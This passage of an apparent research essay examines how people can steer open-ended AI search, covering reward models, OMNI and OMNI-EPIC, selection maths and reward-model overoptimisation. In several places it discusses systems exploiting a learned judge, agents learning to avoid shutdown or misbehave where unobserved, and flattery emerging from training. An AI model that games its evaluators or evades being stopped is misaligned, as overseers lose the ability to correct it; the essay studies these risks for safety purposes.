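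This is mildly encouraging for safety, because if people kept rejecting badly behaved offspring, lines that often produced them would tend to die out. But Picbreeder's users got tidy networks as a side effect of choosing interesting pictures. A person who wants honest agents would be relying on a similar side effect, without knowing whether their choices favour honesty. Pictures also have no motives, so these networks can't show which motives selection would produce in an agent.

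### What the animal analogies support

The fox breeders in Ecoffet and colleagues' paper could see tameness and control which foxes bred. They also had the advantage that what they wanted, what the breeding programme rewarded and what the foxes became inclined to do were very close, because a fox that stays calm around people is most of what anyone means by a tame fox. Breeding tame foxes took 30 generations, about as many rounds of choosing as Woolley and Stanley's users needed for a maze.

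People had no say in which cane toads bred after the release, so the toads are not really a failure of human selection. The people who released them were closer to a designer who sets the starting conditions of an open-ended search and then leaves it alone. The example is a reason to be cautious about predicting how such a process will turn out, and to want people selecting throughout the run.

The "killer bees" are a more troubling case for selection, because the people breeding them were trying to improve honey production, which is easy to measure. But selecting to improve one quality does not keep the others from changing. A person who selects programs for speed, or agents for helpfulness, has the same problem with every quality they aren't checking.

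A large search with a few human reviewers partly resembles all three cases. The reviewers are in the fox breeder's position for the candidates they examine, although they may be checking only one quality, like the people who wanted honey. For the other candidates, they are closer to the people who released the toads. Adding reviewers would leave less of the search unexamined.

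## Training a model of human judgement to guide the search

If reviewers have time for only one candidate in a hundred, a model trained on their choices can score the other 99, as a reward model does in chatbot training. Several groups have built similar models into open-ended search.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. They showed contractors pairs of one- or two-second video clips and asked which they preferred, instead of writing a formula for the reward. Contractors could also call the clips equally good, and the researchers discarded any pair that contractors said they couldn't compare.

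To train the reward model, r, the researchers needed to turn the scores of two clips into a prediction of which one a person would pick. They used a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the person picks A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%. If the person picks B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. The scores change more than they would have if the person had picked A, because the prediction was further off. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

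Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both would change nothing. The model can rank artifacts, but its scores don't show whether an artifact is acceptable. A person comparing two dangerous programs may still prefer one, and the model will learn to give that program the higher score. To train the model to reject both, designers would have to ask people a different question, such as whether each program is safe enough to run.

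The method uses little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so the 700 comparisons in one set of robot experiments would take an hour or less. People gave feedback on under 1% of what the agents did. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. People kept judging new clips as the agent improved, and Christiano and colleagues found that this prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

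Ecoffet and colleagues proposed using such models to guide an open-ended search, which is harder because the search keeps producing things unlike the ones people have already judged. Each of the 2017 reward models covered a single task that the researchers could describe in a sentence or two.

### Choosing tasks that people would find interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a model to decide which tasks an agent should practise. A common approach is to choose tasks with high learning progress, meaning that the agent's success rate has recently changed. Like POET's rule about difficulty, this approach still allows pointless tasks, such as arranging cutlery in slightly different ways.

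To avoid these, OMNI uses a language model as a model of interestingness. People write a lot about what they find interesting or boring, and Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a model trained on this text would have picked up their sense of the difference. OMNI repeats these steps:

1. It tests the agent on each task and corrects the success rate for what random actions would achieve.
2. It compares a fast-moving average of the success rate with a slower one. A larger gap means more learning progress, and a falling rate counts too, because the agent may be forgetting the task.
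3. It tells the language model which tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the others are interesting.
4. It multiplies the weights of the boring tasks by 0.001, then draws the next training tasks at random according to the weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, with 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent would always fail. They also used BabyAI, a grid of rooms containing coloured objects, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. The kitchen allows an unlimited number of tasks, so there the language model GPT-4 proposed the tasks and specified how to check for success.

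| Tasks learned (median of 10 runs) | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and repetitive tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI clearly helped the agents learn more. But Crafter is a fairly easy test of whether a model knows what people find interesting, because most of the boring tasks were the interesting ones with a higher count.

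In a variant of the Crafter test, once the agent could "collect wood", the language model wrongly treated "gather wood" as boring. The agent didn't know any English, so it had to learn the two phrases separately. When the researchers explained this in the prompt, the number of tasks learned rose from 307 to 393, about the same as with the researchers' own labels. A single sentence from a person had corrected hundreds of later choices, and people overseeing a large search need their corrections to have that much effect. However, the researchers had their own labels to compare against, and nobody would have a complete set for a search that invents its own tasks.

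### Writing new environments as code

A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), also creates the environments. It starts with three task descriptions. A language model reads some related tasks from the archive, including ones that earlier agents failed, and describes a new one. It then writes code for the simulation, the rewards and a test for success. If the code doesn't compile, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it. A second check compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. A simulated robot then trains on the task, starting from the skills of a robot that solved a similar one. If the robot fails, the language model can revise the task, for example by making it easier, before the system records it as a failure.

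In one of five short runs, robots learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the second check rejected one. For a longer run of 200 iterations, the researchers skipped the training and assumed that every task could be solved. That run produced tasks as varied as football and clearing restaurant tables. When the researchers removed either the archive or the requests for interesting tasks, the tasks became less varied. The full system also produced more tasks that were both solved and interesting. However, the researchers used a language model to judge which tasks were interesting, so the comparison favours a system designed to produce tasks that such a model rates highly.

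The system's test for success is also sometimes wrong about whether a robot has done what the task description asks. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with the test 72.7% of the time.

A task can be interesting and plausible even though its success test ignores safety. In one published environment, a robot must clear a construction site "while avoiding collisions with the moving construction vehicles". The program deducts one point for each time step in which the robot touches a vehicle, awards ten for each piece of debris in the right bin, and gives 100 for finishing. But the success test checks only that the debris is in the bins and the robot is back near its starting position, so a robot could hit a vehicle repeatedly and still pass. No robot learned to do this, because the task comes from the run without training.

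Faldor and colleagues would eventually like the system to write any code, and to download, install and modify simulators. Its programs now run inside a single physics simulator, which limits the damage they can do. A system with internet access and permission to install software would need a check on what its code does as well as on whether the task is interesting.

### Learning what counts as different

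People usually have to define the categories of a quality-diversity search beforehand. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) learn them from human judgements instead. People look at three artifacts and judge whether the second or the third is more similar to the first. A model is then trained on these judgements to place similar artifacts close together on a two-dimensional map.

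If the person says that B is more like A than C is, the training penalty is max(0, m + D(A,B) − D(A,C)), where D is the distance on the map and m is a margin. With a margin of 1 and distances of 2 from A to B and 2.5 from A to C, the penalty is 0.5. It falls to zero once C is at least one unit further from A than B is. The search then divides the map into a grid and treats each cell as a category. A separate formula or model measures quality, so the human judgements affect only what counts as different.

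The method updates the map at the start of the search and again at 10%, 25% and 50% of the way through. Ding and colleagues tested the effect of these updates on a simulated robot arm, which had to reach as many positions as possible while bending its joints evenly. On a combined measure of quality and variety with a maximum of 100, the method scored 72.5 across everything the search found, compared with 74.8 for a search that had the correct categories from the beginning. A version that used all 1,000 judgements at the start scored 54.5. The method used the same number of judgements as this version, so the difference is good evidence that a model of human judgement needs updating as the search progresses.

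The method also needed few judgements. In a maze test, 200 judgements guided a search through about 200,000 candidates, and the result was nearly as good as when the search used the correct categories.

Those judgements came from software, however, not people. In both robot tests, a program with access to the correct categories supplied the answers. In a third test, on generating varied pictures from a written prompt, the answers came from DreamSim, a model trained on people's judgements of about 20,000 sets of three images. People did evaluate the finished pictures, and 58% of their responses favoured the method's sets, while 32% favoured sets of the best-scoring pictures from an ordinary image generator.

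Ding and colleagues also reversed 20% of the simulated answers in the robot-arm test, and their method still beat the version that received perfect answers at the start. This is reassuring about careless reviewers, whose mistakes are fairly random, but less so about mistakes that most people would make in the same way, since these would not cancel out. The method in *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) also learns from people what counts as different, and it matched their requirements much better than methods that learned from the data alone.

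Neither method's similarity judgements measure safety. If a reviewer correctly reports that two harmful programs do harm in different ways, the search could put them in separate cells and look for the best program of each kind.

### Letting a language model judge quality and variety

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, hand both judgements to a language model. People choose the categories and write the questions. For a search for short stories about a spy and a politician, the categories might run from romance to horror. The search then works as follows:

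1. It picks a story from the archive and uses it as an example from which a language model writes a new one.
2. It asks a language model whether the new story is good and on topic, and takes the probability of a "yes" as the basis for the quality score.
3. It asks which genre the story belongs to, and uses the probabilities of the possible answers to place it in a category.
4. It keeps the story if the category is empty or if the story scores higher than the one already there.

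The researchers ran this for 2,000 iterations on stories and on opinions about eating vegetables. The method clearly beat simpler ways of generating text on the language model's scores, but human readers saw much less improvement. Six annotators, drawn from the co-authors and their colleagues, rated texts without knowing which method had produced them. On a combined measure of quality and variety, the method scored 0.772, against 0.767 for simply giving the language model the same three examples every time. The annotators rated the texts from that simpler approach slightly higher for quality, with an average of 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.9. This small study suggests that a language model's scores can be a poor guide to whether people will see an improvement.

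The model was better at sorting texts into categories, agreeing with people 83% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. In a further test, GPT-4 wrote poems in 25 combinations of genre and tone. The search scored 130 after 200 iterations, while 200 separately generated poems scored 76, though GPT-4 was again judging its own poems.

People still have to anticipate which differences matter. When Bradley and colleagues asked for stories about a spy and a politician that varied in which one was the hero, many concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two interacted. The researchers also suspected that some of the highest-scoring texts had exploited the judge.

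### Adding safety to the model's judgement

The experiments with these four designs measured learning, interest, quality or variety, but not safety.

| Design | What comes from people | When people can update it | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI | Text used to train the language model; the prompts | When they rewrite a prompt | Tasks learned |
| OMNI-EPIC | The same, plus three starting tasks | When they rewrite a prompt | Variety of tasks; interesting tasks solved |
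| Quality Diversity through Human Feedback | Similarity judgements, which a program or model supplied in the tests | Four times, all by the halfway point | Quality and variety |
| Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback | Text used to train the language model; prompts, examples and categories | When they rewrite a prompt or category | Quality and variety |

In an appendix on safety, Zhang and colleagues suggest updating OMNI's model of interestingness with human feedback, much as developers train a reward model. They also suggest using feedback from another AI system to make the search less likely to select a dangerous task. They say further research is needed to understand how well either method would work. In the main paper, they propose the same kind of human updating because they expect any model to develop faults once a search optimises against it. In 2025, Sheth and colleagues similarly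 recommended using feedback to update a system's safety objectives during the run.

A safety judgement would need to be applied more strictly than a judgement about interest. OMNI gives boring tasks a thousandth of their usual weight, so it still chooses them occasionally. If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones had equal learning progress, the boring ones would make up about six in every 1,000 choices. That wastes very little practice, but six attempts at something dangerous might be too many. Dangerous tasks should have a weight of zero, and the system would need a rule for cases where the model's judgement is uncertain.

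OMNI-EPIC's second check is a convenient place for such a judgement, because it covers both the description and the code and can reject a task before any robot trains on it. A safety model there could flag environments that reward something harmful, or success tests that leave out a condition in the description. It might have caught the problem with the bulldozer.

A model that takes only task descriptions as input cannot assess how an agent will carry them out. "Collect wood" is a harmless instruction, but an agent could follow it by dismantling somebody's house. Christiano and colleagues had people judge clips of what their agents did. A safety model for open-ended search would need similar evidence about behaviour, which is available only after an agent has started acting.

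## Whether steering is preference-based training under another name

A model that predicts which tasks people find interesting does much the same job as a reward model, so steering an open-ended search may be preference-based training under another name. This could mean that steering gives a system the same information as preference-based training (human judgements of samples), has the same effect on what the system produces, or fails under the same condition. These claims need separate tests, because a person's action can reveal a preference without anyone using it for training.

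### What people's actions reveal

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost anything a person does to a robot as a choice that reveals what the person wants. To interpret an action this way, a designer has to specify what else the person could have done and what robot behaviour each option would lead to. The designer then assumes that people usually pick the option that leads to the behaviour they prefer. The formula that Christiano and colleagues used for comparing video clips covers the simplest case, where the person has only two options.

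Switching a robot off also fits, because it reveals that the person would rather the robot stay still than finish what it was doing. Pushing a robot's arm aside, giving it an instruction in words, and writing a reward formula for it can be treated the same way. A reward formula is evidence of preference because the person chose it over other formulas, presumably expecting it to produce better behaviour.

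Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the person's options can make these inferences wrong. Somebody might stop a search because the computing budget has run out. A system that treated every stop as disapproval would then learn to avoid whatever it was doing at the time.

Selecting, changing incentives, stopping and reshaping can all supply preference data in this way. Understanding does not, because a person who studies how a program works has not chosen between two behaviours.

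### What repeated selection optimises

Suppose a search holds a large collection of artifacts, and p(x) is artifact x's share of it. One round of selection multiplies this share by a weight w(x), which is higher for artifacts that people choose more often, and then rescales all the shares so that they add up to one. Any positive weight equals exp(r(x)/b) for some score r(x), where b is a constant, and a larger b means that differences in score affect people's choices less. If the weights stay the same and there is no mutation, the shares after T rounds are

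p_T(x) ∝ p_0(x) · exp(T · r(x) / b)

where p_0 is the starting distribution and ∝ means "is proportional to".

In reward training, developers usually penalise a system for moving away from its starting behaviour, since it might otherwise find strange outputs that the reward model happens to score highly. They look for the distribution p that maximises

(average of r(x) under p) − β · D(p, p_0)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and β is the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximizes the quantity above is p*(x) ∝ p_0(x) · exp(r(x)/β). The quantity equals β · log Z − β · D(p, p*), where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in p* sum to one. Since D is never negative and equals zero only when p is p*, the quantity is largest at p*.

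The two formulas match when β = b/T. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) derived this result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* for b = 1, with people choosing from a very large number of candidates at once. With fewer candidates, the match is only approximate and selection is weaker. For example, if people pick one of four pictures, no type of picture can more than quadruple its share in a round.

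Chatbot developers choose the strength of the penalty, but in repeated selection it falls with every round without anyone deciding to lower it. Suppose a harmful but appealing type of program makes up 1% of a collection, and people choose it at twice the rate of everything else. These programs might run faster because they skip a safety check, and people may have noticed only the speed, without liking the harm.

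| Rounds of selection | Harmful type's share | Equivalent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | b |
| 3 | 7% | b/3 |
| 5 | 24% | b/5 |
| 7 | 56% | b/7 |
| 10 | 91% | b/10 |

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, if this continues, the collection ends up containing only the best-rated artifacts it started with. They also demonstrate the effect with an image generator trained on photographs in ten categories. At each step the generator produced 50,000 images, a simulated chooser kept 2,500, and the generator trained on those. When the chooser favoured aeroplanes, the generator ended up producing almost nothing else. In another test, the chooser favoured any image that a classifier could label confidently, whatever its category. The images still became increasingly unevenly distributed across the categories, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others.

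Adding original material in every round limits the drift. When the researchers trained the generator on a mixture that was two-thirds real photographs, the categories stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose. In the example of the harmful programs, taking two-thirds of each generation from the starting collection would hold the harmful type at about 2%. If only half came from the starting collection, the harmful type would level off at about 7%, and if only a tenth did, at about 80%. But an open-ended search is supposed to move away from its starting collection, so drawing heavily on it would defeat the purpose.

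### Mutation, novelty and the archive

In the calculation above, an artifact that starts with a share of zero stays at zero, because selection alone can only change the proportions of what is already there. The limit is less strict for a language model, which gives almost every possible text some tiny probability. But an output that starts at one in a billion would still need about 30 rounds of doubling to become as common as everything else combined.

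Mutation removes this limit. Hughes and colleagues attribute the novelty of POET's obstacle courses to mutation, and say that people can learn from the courses because each mutation is small, which makes a course's ancestors a good guide to its features. An equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe biological evolution separates the effect of mutation from that of selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning in language models:

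change in the average trait = Cov(w, s) + E(w · Δs)

Here s measures the trait, for instance 1 for a harmful program and 0 for a harmless one, and the weights w average one. The first term, a covariance, is positive when people choose artifacts with the trait more often than artifacts without it. The second is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by w. In Soubki and colleagues' work on language models, the second term is zero for any trait visible in the output, because the same text always has the same trait. In an evolutionary search, mutation can make this term large.

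Suppose 10% of programs are harmful and people choose them half as often as harmless ones. Selection alone would reduce their share to about 5%. But if 6% of the harmless programs' offspring mutate into harmful ones, their share rises to about 11%, even though people favour harmless programs. Reward training without mutation would not have this problem.

Novelty search makes the difference larger. The penalty in reward training discourages a system from producing outputs unlike its initial ones, while novelty search rewards it for doing so. Combining human selection with a reward for novelty therefore loses some of the protection the penalty was meant to provide.

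In quality-diversity search, the archive can limit the spread of harmful artifacts but also preserve them, because artifacts compete only within their own category. If a harmful but appealing type of artifact belongs to one category out of 100, it can fill only 1% of the archive, unless its offspring take over other categories. But a harmful artifact that people dislike can stay in the archive indefinitely if it scores best in its category, unless somebody deliberately removes it.

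### When the judgements are wrong

The score r(x) reflects what people choose, which may differ from what an artifact is worth. Suppose r(x) is the artifact's real value v(x) plus an error e(x). After T rounds, the factor exp(T · r(x)/b) equals exp(T · v(x)/b) · exp(T · e(x)/b), so selection amplifies the error as strongly as the value. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many rounds, but if most people overrate the same kind of artifact, the effect grows with every round. Reward training has the same problem because it optimises the same score.

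Human selection and preference-based training therefore both fail when people can't reliably judge what the system produces. An open-ended search will probably reach that point sooner, because it has to keep producing artifacts unlike the ones people already know how to judge.

Original material also cannot fully make up for judgements that are bad enough. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), researchers corrupted 20% of the comparisons that determined which images a generator trained on, and adding a limited amount of real data did not repair the damage.

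People's preferences may also change as they see more of a system's output, as Sheth and colleagues worried. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyse this mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. If a generator trains only on outputs that users have picked, whichever type of output starts with an advantage eventually dominates, because users come to like what they see and then pick more of it. If training also includes enough reference data, the system reaches the same outcome wherever it starts. This strengthens the theoretical case for the worry, but it doesn't establish how quickly real people's preferences would shift.

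Harmful traits can spread even when every judgement is correct. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each question came with an answer that another person had supposedly suggested. When at least half of these suggestions were correct during training, the model learned to follow them, and by the end it followed almost every wrong suggestion in a test. When a quarter or fewer were correct, it didn't learn to follow them. The reward never depended on agreement, but in the first case the model was often right when it agreed.

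Soubki and colleagues compare this to the fox-breeding experiment that Ecoffet and colleagues also cite. Breeders selected the foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Similarly, a person who correctly selects the most useful agents could get flattering ones without ever preferring flattery. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

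### How far each function reduces to preference-based training

| Function | Does it supply preference data? | Does it have the same effect as reward training? | Does it fail when people misjudge artifacts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Yes | Yes, for the selection step | Yes |
| Changing incentives | Yes | If people compare results, but not if they impose a fixed limit | In part |
| Reshaping finished products | Yes | If people breed or train them, but not if they edit or restrict them | In part |
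| Stopping | Yes | Only if stops affect training or reproduction | Only if the decision depends on judging the artifact |
| Understanding | No, unless people rate the explanations | No | No, but it fails when people can't follow the explanations |

Steering by selecting artifacts reduces fully to preference-based training. Mutation and the archive determine which artifacts a person can choose from, but the person's contribution is the weight w, and the derivation applies to w whether or not anyone trains a reward model.

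Changing a system's incentives amounts to preference-based training when a person tries two settings, looks at samples from each, and keeps the setting that gave better results. The person is choosing between settings instead of between artifacts, and a setting that produces attractive but harmful artifacts can still be chosen. Steering differs from preference-based training when the person makes something impossible, for example by removing a program's internet access, because the program can't regain that access by scoring well. The person also needs to know only that internet access is dangerous, and doesn't have to evaluate thousands of programs.

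Chatbot developers first train a model to predict text, then use human preferences to reshape the finished model into a helpful one. People who breed or train the products of an open-ended search use the same method and face the same limits. But they can also delete part of a program or restrict what it may do without rating samples.

Stopping an agent can prevent harm even if the agent never learns from it, as when someone switches off a robot that is about to hit a person. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) distinguish several kinds of intervention in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robots that improve how they learn. A person can take control to prevent harm, correct an action so that the robot can learn from it, audit an outcome to decide whether an attempt succeeded, or approve a change to the system. Luo and colleagues want developers to record these roles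 separately, because otherwise one intervention might count as a safety measure, as training data and as evidence that the robot works on its own.

Mixing up these roles can also teach a robot to repeat its mistakes. Suppose a robot's grip starts to slip and a person takes over and finishes lifting the object. If the training data record the whole attempt as a success, the robot may learn to use the same bad grip again. Luo and colleagues describe a method, TORL-VLA, that avoids this by giving the robot's earlier actions no credit for a success that came after a person took over.

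Another risk of feeding stops back into training is that an agent rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to avoid being stopped. Luo and colleagues cite 2016 work by Orseau and Armstrong on designing agents that learn neither to seek interruptions nor to avoid them. Some standard learning algorithms already have this property, and researchers can modify others to have it.

An evolutionary search needs similar care, even if nobody calls the stops training data. If a stopped agent leaves no offspring, the stop selects against it. Over many generations, this favours agents that nobody stops. Some of them will be harmless, but others may misbehave only where people aren't looking. Designers could avoid this pressure by letting stopped agents reproduce as often as the rest, but that would let dangerous lineages continue. Stopping the entire search avoids the problem, as long as nobody uses the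 stop to choose what the next search starts from.

Understanding a system doesn't reduce to preference-based training, because its purpose is to improve people's judgement before they apply it. Hughes and colleagues define an artifact as learnable if seeing more of the system's history helps an observer predict it. This doesn't depend on whether the observer likes the artifact, since a person can understand a computer virus well without liking it. But if developers train a system to produce explanations that people rate highly, those explanations are themselves products of preference-based training, and the system may learn to give explanations that are convincing but wrong.

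### Agents that go beyond human preferences

Reducing steering to preference-based training is awkward for Ecoffet and colleagues. They suggest guiding a search with a model of human preferences, but in the same paper they list modelling human preferences as an objective among examples of top-down safety work that they think may conflict with open-ended search.

Ecoffet and colleagues argue from the example of people outgrowing evolution's incentives. They add that a society organised solely to maximise reproduction would have eliminated love, justice and creativity as inefficient. By analogy, an agent held tightly to today's human preferences might never get beyond our mistakes.

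Ecoffet and colleagues compare two ways of organising science. If a central agency decided what scientists worked on and whom they could tell, progress would suffer badly. But complete freedom to study and publish anything might lead to better biological weapons. They say it is unclear how to get most of the benefit with little of the risk.

The derivation supports part of this argument. Repeatedly selecting what people like best eventually leaves only the best-rated part of the starting collection, which is close to the opposite of open-endedness. Picbreeder's users would have lost many of their best pictures this way, because most of those pictures had parents that were not top-rated.

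The moral part of the analogy with evolution is weaker. In an AI project, people would take evolution's place, and the agents would go beyond what people want. Ecoffet and colleagues treat evolution as if its ideal objective had been beneficial intelligence, which makes moral philosophy and birth control look like successes. If the objective had been reproduction, birth control would be a serious failure. An agent that abandons its incentives could move closer to what people ideally want or further from it.

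Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that if moral realism is correct, meaning that some ethical claims are objectively true, capable agents may be more likely to reason their way to the same moral conclusions as people. They acknowledge that philosophers dispute this view. Even if it is true, an agent could know what is right and not care, like the paperclip maker they imagine.

People could reduce the conflict by ruling out unacceptable artifacts instead of ranking artifacts by preference. If every acceptable artifact has a weight of 1 and every unacceptable one a weight of 0, multiplying by these weights ten times has the same effect as doing it once. The search therefore does not narrow towards people's favourites, and it can still explore things they find dull or strange. If the harmful type in the earlier example passed as acceptable, its share would stay near 1% as long as people rejected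 little else, whereas ranking would raise it to 56% in seven rounds. But a veto depends on people recognising harm, and a harmful program that looks acceptable will stay in the collection and can have offspring.

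## What happens when search pushes hard on a model of human judgement

A model trained on people's judgements of a system's artifacts would make mistakes even if those people never did. It learns from a limited number of comparisons and has to extrapolate to everything else. A search that keeps the highest-scoring artifacts will tend to keep those the model has scored too high. If the search continues for long enough, the artifacts can get worse while their scores keep rising. This is overoptimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

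*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Suppose longer answers were better in every comparison used to train a reward model. At first, picking high-scoring answers improves quality, because length and quality go together. But the search soon reaches answers longer than any in the training data, where extra length no longer helps and may make the answer tedious. No one in the training data rejected an answer for being too long, so the reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores.

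### Measuring overoptimisation with a stand-in for people

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far developers can push before this happens. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same requests. The gold model scored both answers, and the researchers recorded the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons.
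2. They trained other reward models on the comparisons. All of these were smaller than the gold model, and the smallest had about one two-thousandth of its parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.
3. They optimised the language model's answers against one of the smaller reward models.
4. The gold model scored the resulting answers, which showed whether they had really improved.

One way to optimise is to pick the best of n, meaning that the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that this formula fitted the results:

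true reward = d(a − bd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

The logarithm is natural, and the quantity under the square root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the picked answers and ordinary ones. It is zero when n is 1, about 1.84 when n is 16, and about 5.9 when n is 1,000. The constant a measures how quickly true reward rises at first, and b measures how quickly the reward model's faults cancel the gains. True reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

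Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula, d(a − b log d). Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The researchers also optimised language models of two sizes. The larger one started out better and gained less, but it did not overoptimise more.

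Random noise in the scores cannot explain the fall. Suppose each score is an artifact's true value plus independent noise, and both vary by the same amount. An artifact that scores two points above average then has an expected true value one point above average, so a higher score still means a better artifact on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. This is a bad sign for open-ended search, which is meant to produce such outputs.

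The gold model also defined what counted as good, so the experiments leave out errors that human judges make themselves.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

Developers can also train a system directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods have the same problem, and that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits them well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

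The 2022 experiments left open exactly how much extra human judgement helps. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated them with a much larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They picked the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest true reward that each reward model could reach. This peak grew very slowly, in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The pattern still held, though a little less closely, when noise reversed about a third of the comparisons.

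They also derived a ceiling on the average gain:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the divergence from the starting system, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit, so more comparisons don't raise it if the system hasn't moved far from where it started, and moving further doesn't raise it if there are few comparisons.

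Even in the most favourable case, where p is 1, doubling the ceiling set by 1,000 comparisons would take about eight trillion comparisons if they are what limits the gain. The derivation assumes that the developers choose all the comparisons in advance and that quality follows a bell curve. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the result with human judgements, or by training a system instead of picking among its answers.

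### Ten rounds of selection

All these measurements come from language models answering requests, so applying them to open-ended search is an extrapolation. An invented example can still show how quickly the problem might appear. Suppose that a is 1 and b is 0.2, and that in each round the search makes 16 variants and builds on the one its reward model scores highest. Suppose also that each round adds 1.84 to the total divergence.

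| Rounds | Total divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 1.92 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 5.51 | 2.35 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 9.18 | 3.03 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 18.35 | 4.28 | 0.61 |
| 14 | 25.69 | 5.07 | −0.07 |

True reward peaks in the third round, and after 14 rounds the artifacts are slightly worse than those the search began with. Someone watching the reward model's scores would see no sign of this decline. Gao and colleagues found that these scores eventually rise roughly in proportion to d. If that holds here, they would more than triple between the first round and the tenth.

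The timing of the peak depends heavily on the invented numbers. A better reward model, with b at 0.1, would put the peak at about round 14 and double its height. The later rows also go beyond the evidence, because Gao and colleagues tested their formula only up to a divergence of about 10.

Adding up the divergences is a fairly generous assumption. If winners competed against other winners, with no mutation, ten rounds would amount to picking the best of 16¹⁰ artifacts, or about a trillion. The divergence would be about 27, and true reward would be below its starting level. In their analysis of repeated training, Gao and colleagues instead assume that d adds up, which would bring true reward below its starting level by the fourth round. Mutation or an archive that keeps older artifacts available would change these figures.

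The ceiling from Aouad and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many human comparisons such a search would need. The number of comparisons limits the gain unless it grows exponentially with the divergence, by a factor of about six for each further round of best-of-16. Ten rounds would need at least 47 million comparisons. At four seconds each, about the pace of the contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues, they would take 26 years of full-time work.

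### Why novelty search finds a judge's blind spots

Evolutionary search was exploiting learned models of human judgement years before Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, took networks that recognised photographs or handwritten digits and searched for images that the networks would label with high confidence. Some searches used evolution, and others used gradients to adjust an image directly. They found images that people could not recognise but that the networks labelled with 99.99% confidence. One network, for example, labelled white-noise static as a lion with near certainty.

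The networks had been trained to tell photographs of lions from those of libraries and other things, but not to handle static. A person could have rejected the image at a glance, so human review would work well in this case. But rejecting everything unrecognisable would also throw out the strange digit images that Clune later described, which trained another network faster than real examples did.

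Search can find a judge's blind spots without being designed to. Suppose all the candidates are equally good, and the judge's errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for familiar artifacts and 1 for unfamiliar ones. The largest of 16 such errors is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above zero, so the judge will overrate the best-scoring of 16 familiar artifacts by about 0.18 on average, and the best-scoring of 16 unfamiliar ones by about 1.77. If all 32 compete, an unfamiliar one will nearly always get the highest score.

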